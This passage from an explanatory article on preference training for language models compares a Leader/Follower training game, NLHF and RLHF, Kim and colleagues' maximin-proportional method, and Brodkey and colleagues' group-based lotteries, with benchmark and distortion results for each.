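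They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using a larger language model as the judge. One network played both roles and was prompted to improve the previous answer when it was the Follower. IFEval, the second benchmark in the table, tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check.

| 8-billion-parameter model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
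| Before preference training | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Trained with DPO | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The Follower's revisions scored highest with the AlpacaEval judge, but they broke checkable instructions more often than any other version's answers. Pásztor and colleagues suggest the longer prompt may be partly responsible, since even the untrained model did worse in the Follower's role.

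### Shares for minorities

When there is a Condorcet winner, NLHF without a penalty gives no weight to the people who oppose that winner. In the first matrix, these include the 48% who rank A last. RLHF would pick B, which serves them better, so NLHF is not always better for minorities.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want each response's probability to reflect how many people rank it first. The matrix doesn't show that number, but it does give an upper limit. Anyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each rival, so the share of people who rank A first cannot exceed A's worst pairwise result, which is its maximin score. Kim and colleagues therefore make each response's probability proportional to its maximin score. For the first matrix, the scores add up to 1.40, so each response's probability is its score divided by 1.40.

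| First matrix | Maximin score | Probability | People who rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 37% | 52% |
| B | 0.48 | 34% | 28% |
| C | 0.20 | 14% | 0% |
| D | 0.20 | 14% | 20% |

Each response gets at least 1/1.40, or 71%, of its share of first places. The drawback is that C gets 14% even though it is nobody's favourite. The guarantee weakens as the sum of the scores grows, and Kim and colleagues show that with M responses, no rule based on the matrix can always guarantee each response more than 2/M of its share.

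The method is also very sensitive to copies. If we replace A in the second matrix with six identical copies, each keeps the score of 0.45, and their combined probability is 78%, up from 38% for A alone. A developer would have to merge duplicates first, which is hard because a language model can word the same answer in many ways.

No rule can both guarantee every group a share of the probability and always pick the Condorcet winner, so Kim and colleagues add a setting that trades one goal against the other. Raising this setting shifts probability toward responses with high maximin scores until only the maximin winner is left. They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability by its share of first-place rankings and took the lowest result.

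| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, lowest setting | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, highest setting | 77.8% | 0 |

Representing everyone's favourites therefore lowered the win rate by about 18 points. In a test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, both the drop in win rate and the benefit were smaller. When the groups differed in the style of answer they preferred, the proportional method had a win rate of 84.0% and a lowest ratio of 0.50, compared with 84.8% and 0.38 for DPO. When the groups differed in expertise, the lowest ratio was 0.14 for the proportional method and 0.13 for DPO. These measurements were noisy because another language model classified the responses by group.

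A proportional policy still gives many people an answer meant for somebody else. If the developer knows something about each user, the model can give different groups different answers. Brodkey and colleagues keep a separate lottery for each group and serve each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. Each comparison a user makes updates all of those lotteries. With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case limit D that NLHF guarantees only for the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite, and training can move far enough from the starting model to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

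In the main tests, people always chose the option they had rated higher. The worst-served group's distortion in the coffee data was 1.08 with the group-based method, 1.28 with NLHF and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. NLHF therefore left some groups worse off than random serving did, even though it raised average utility. For the answers about the sky, the figures were 1.07 for the group-based method, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for picking at random from a set that included two factually wrong answers. The group-based method can protect only groups that the developer names in advance, and it requires data on who belongs to them both during training and when the model is in use.
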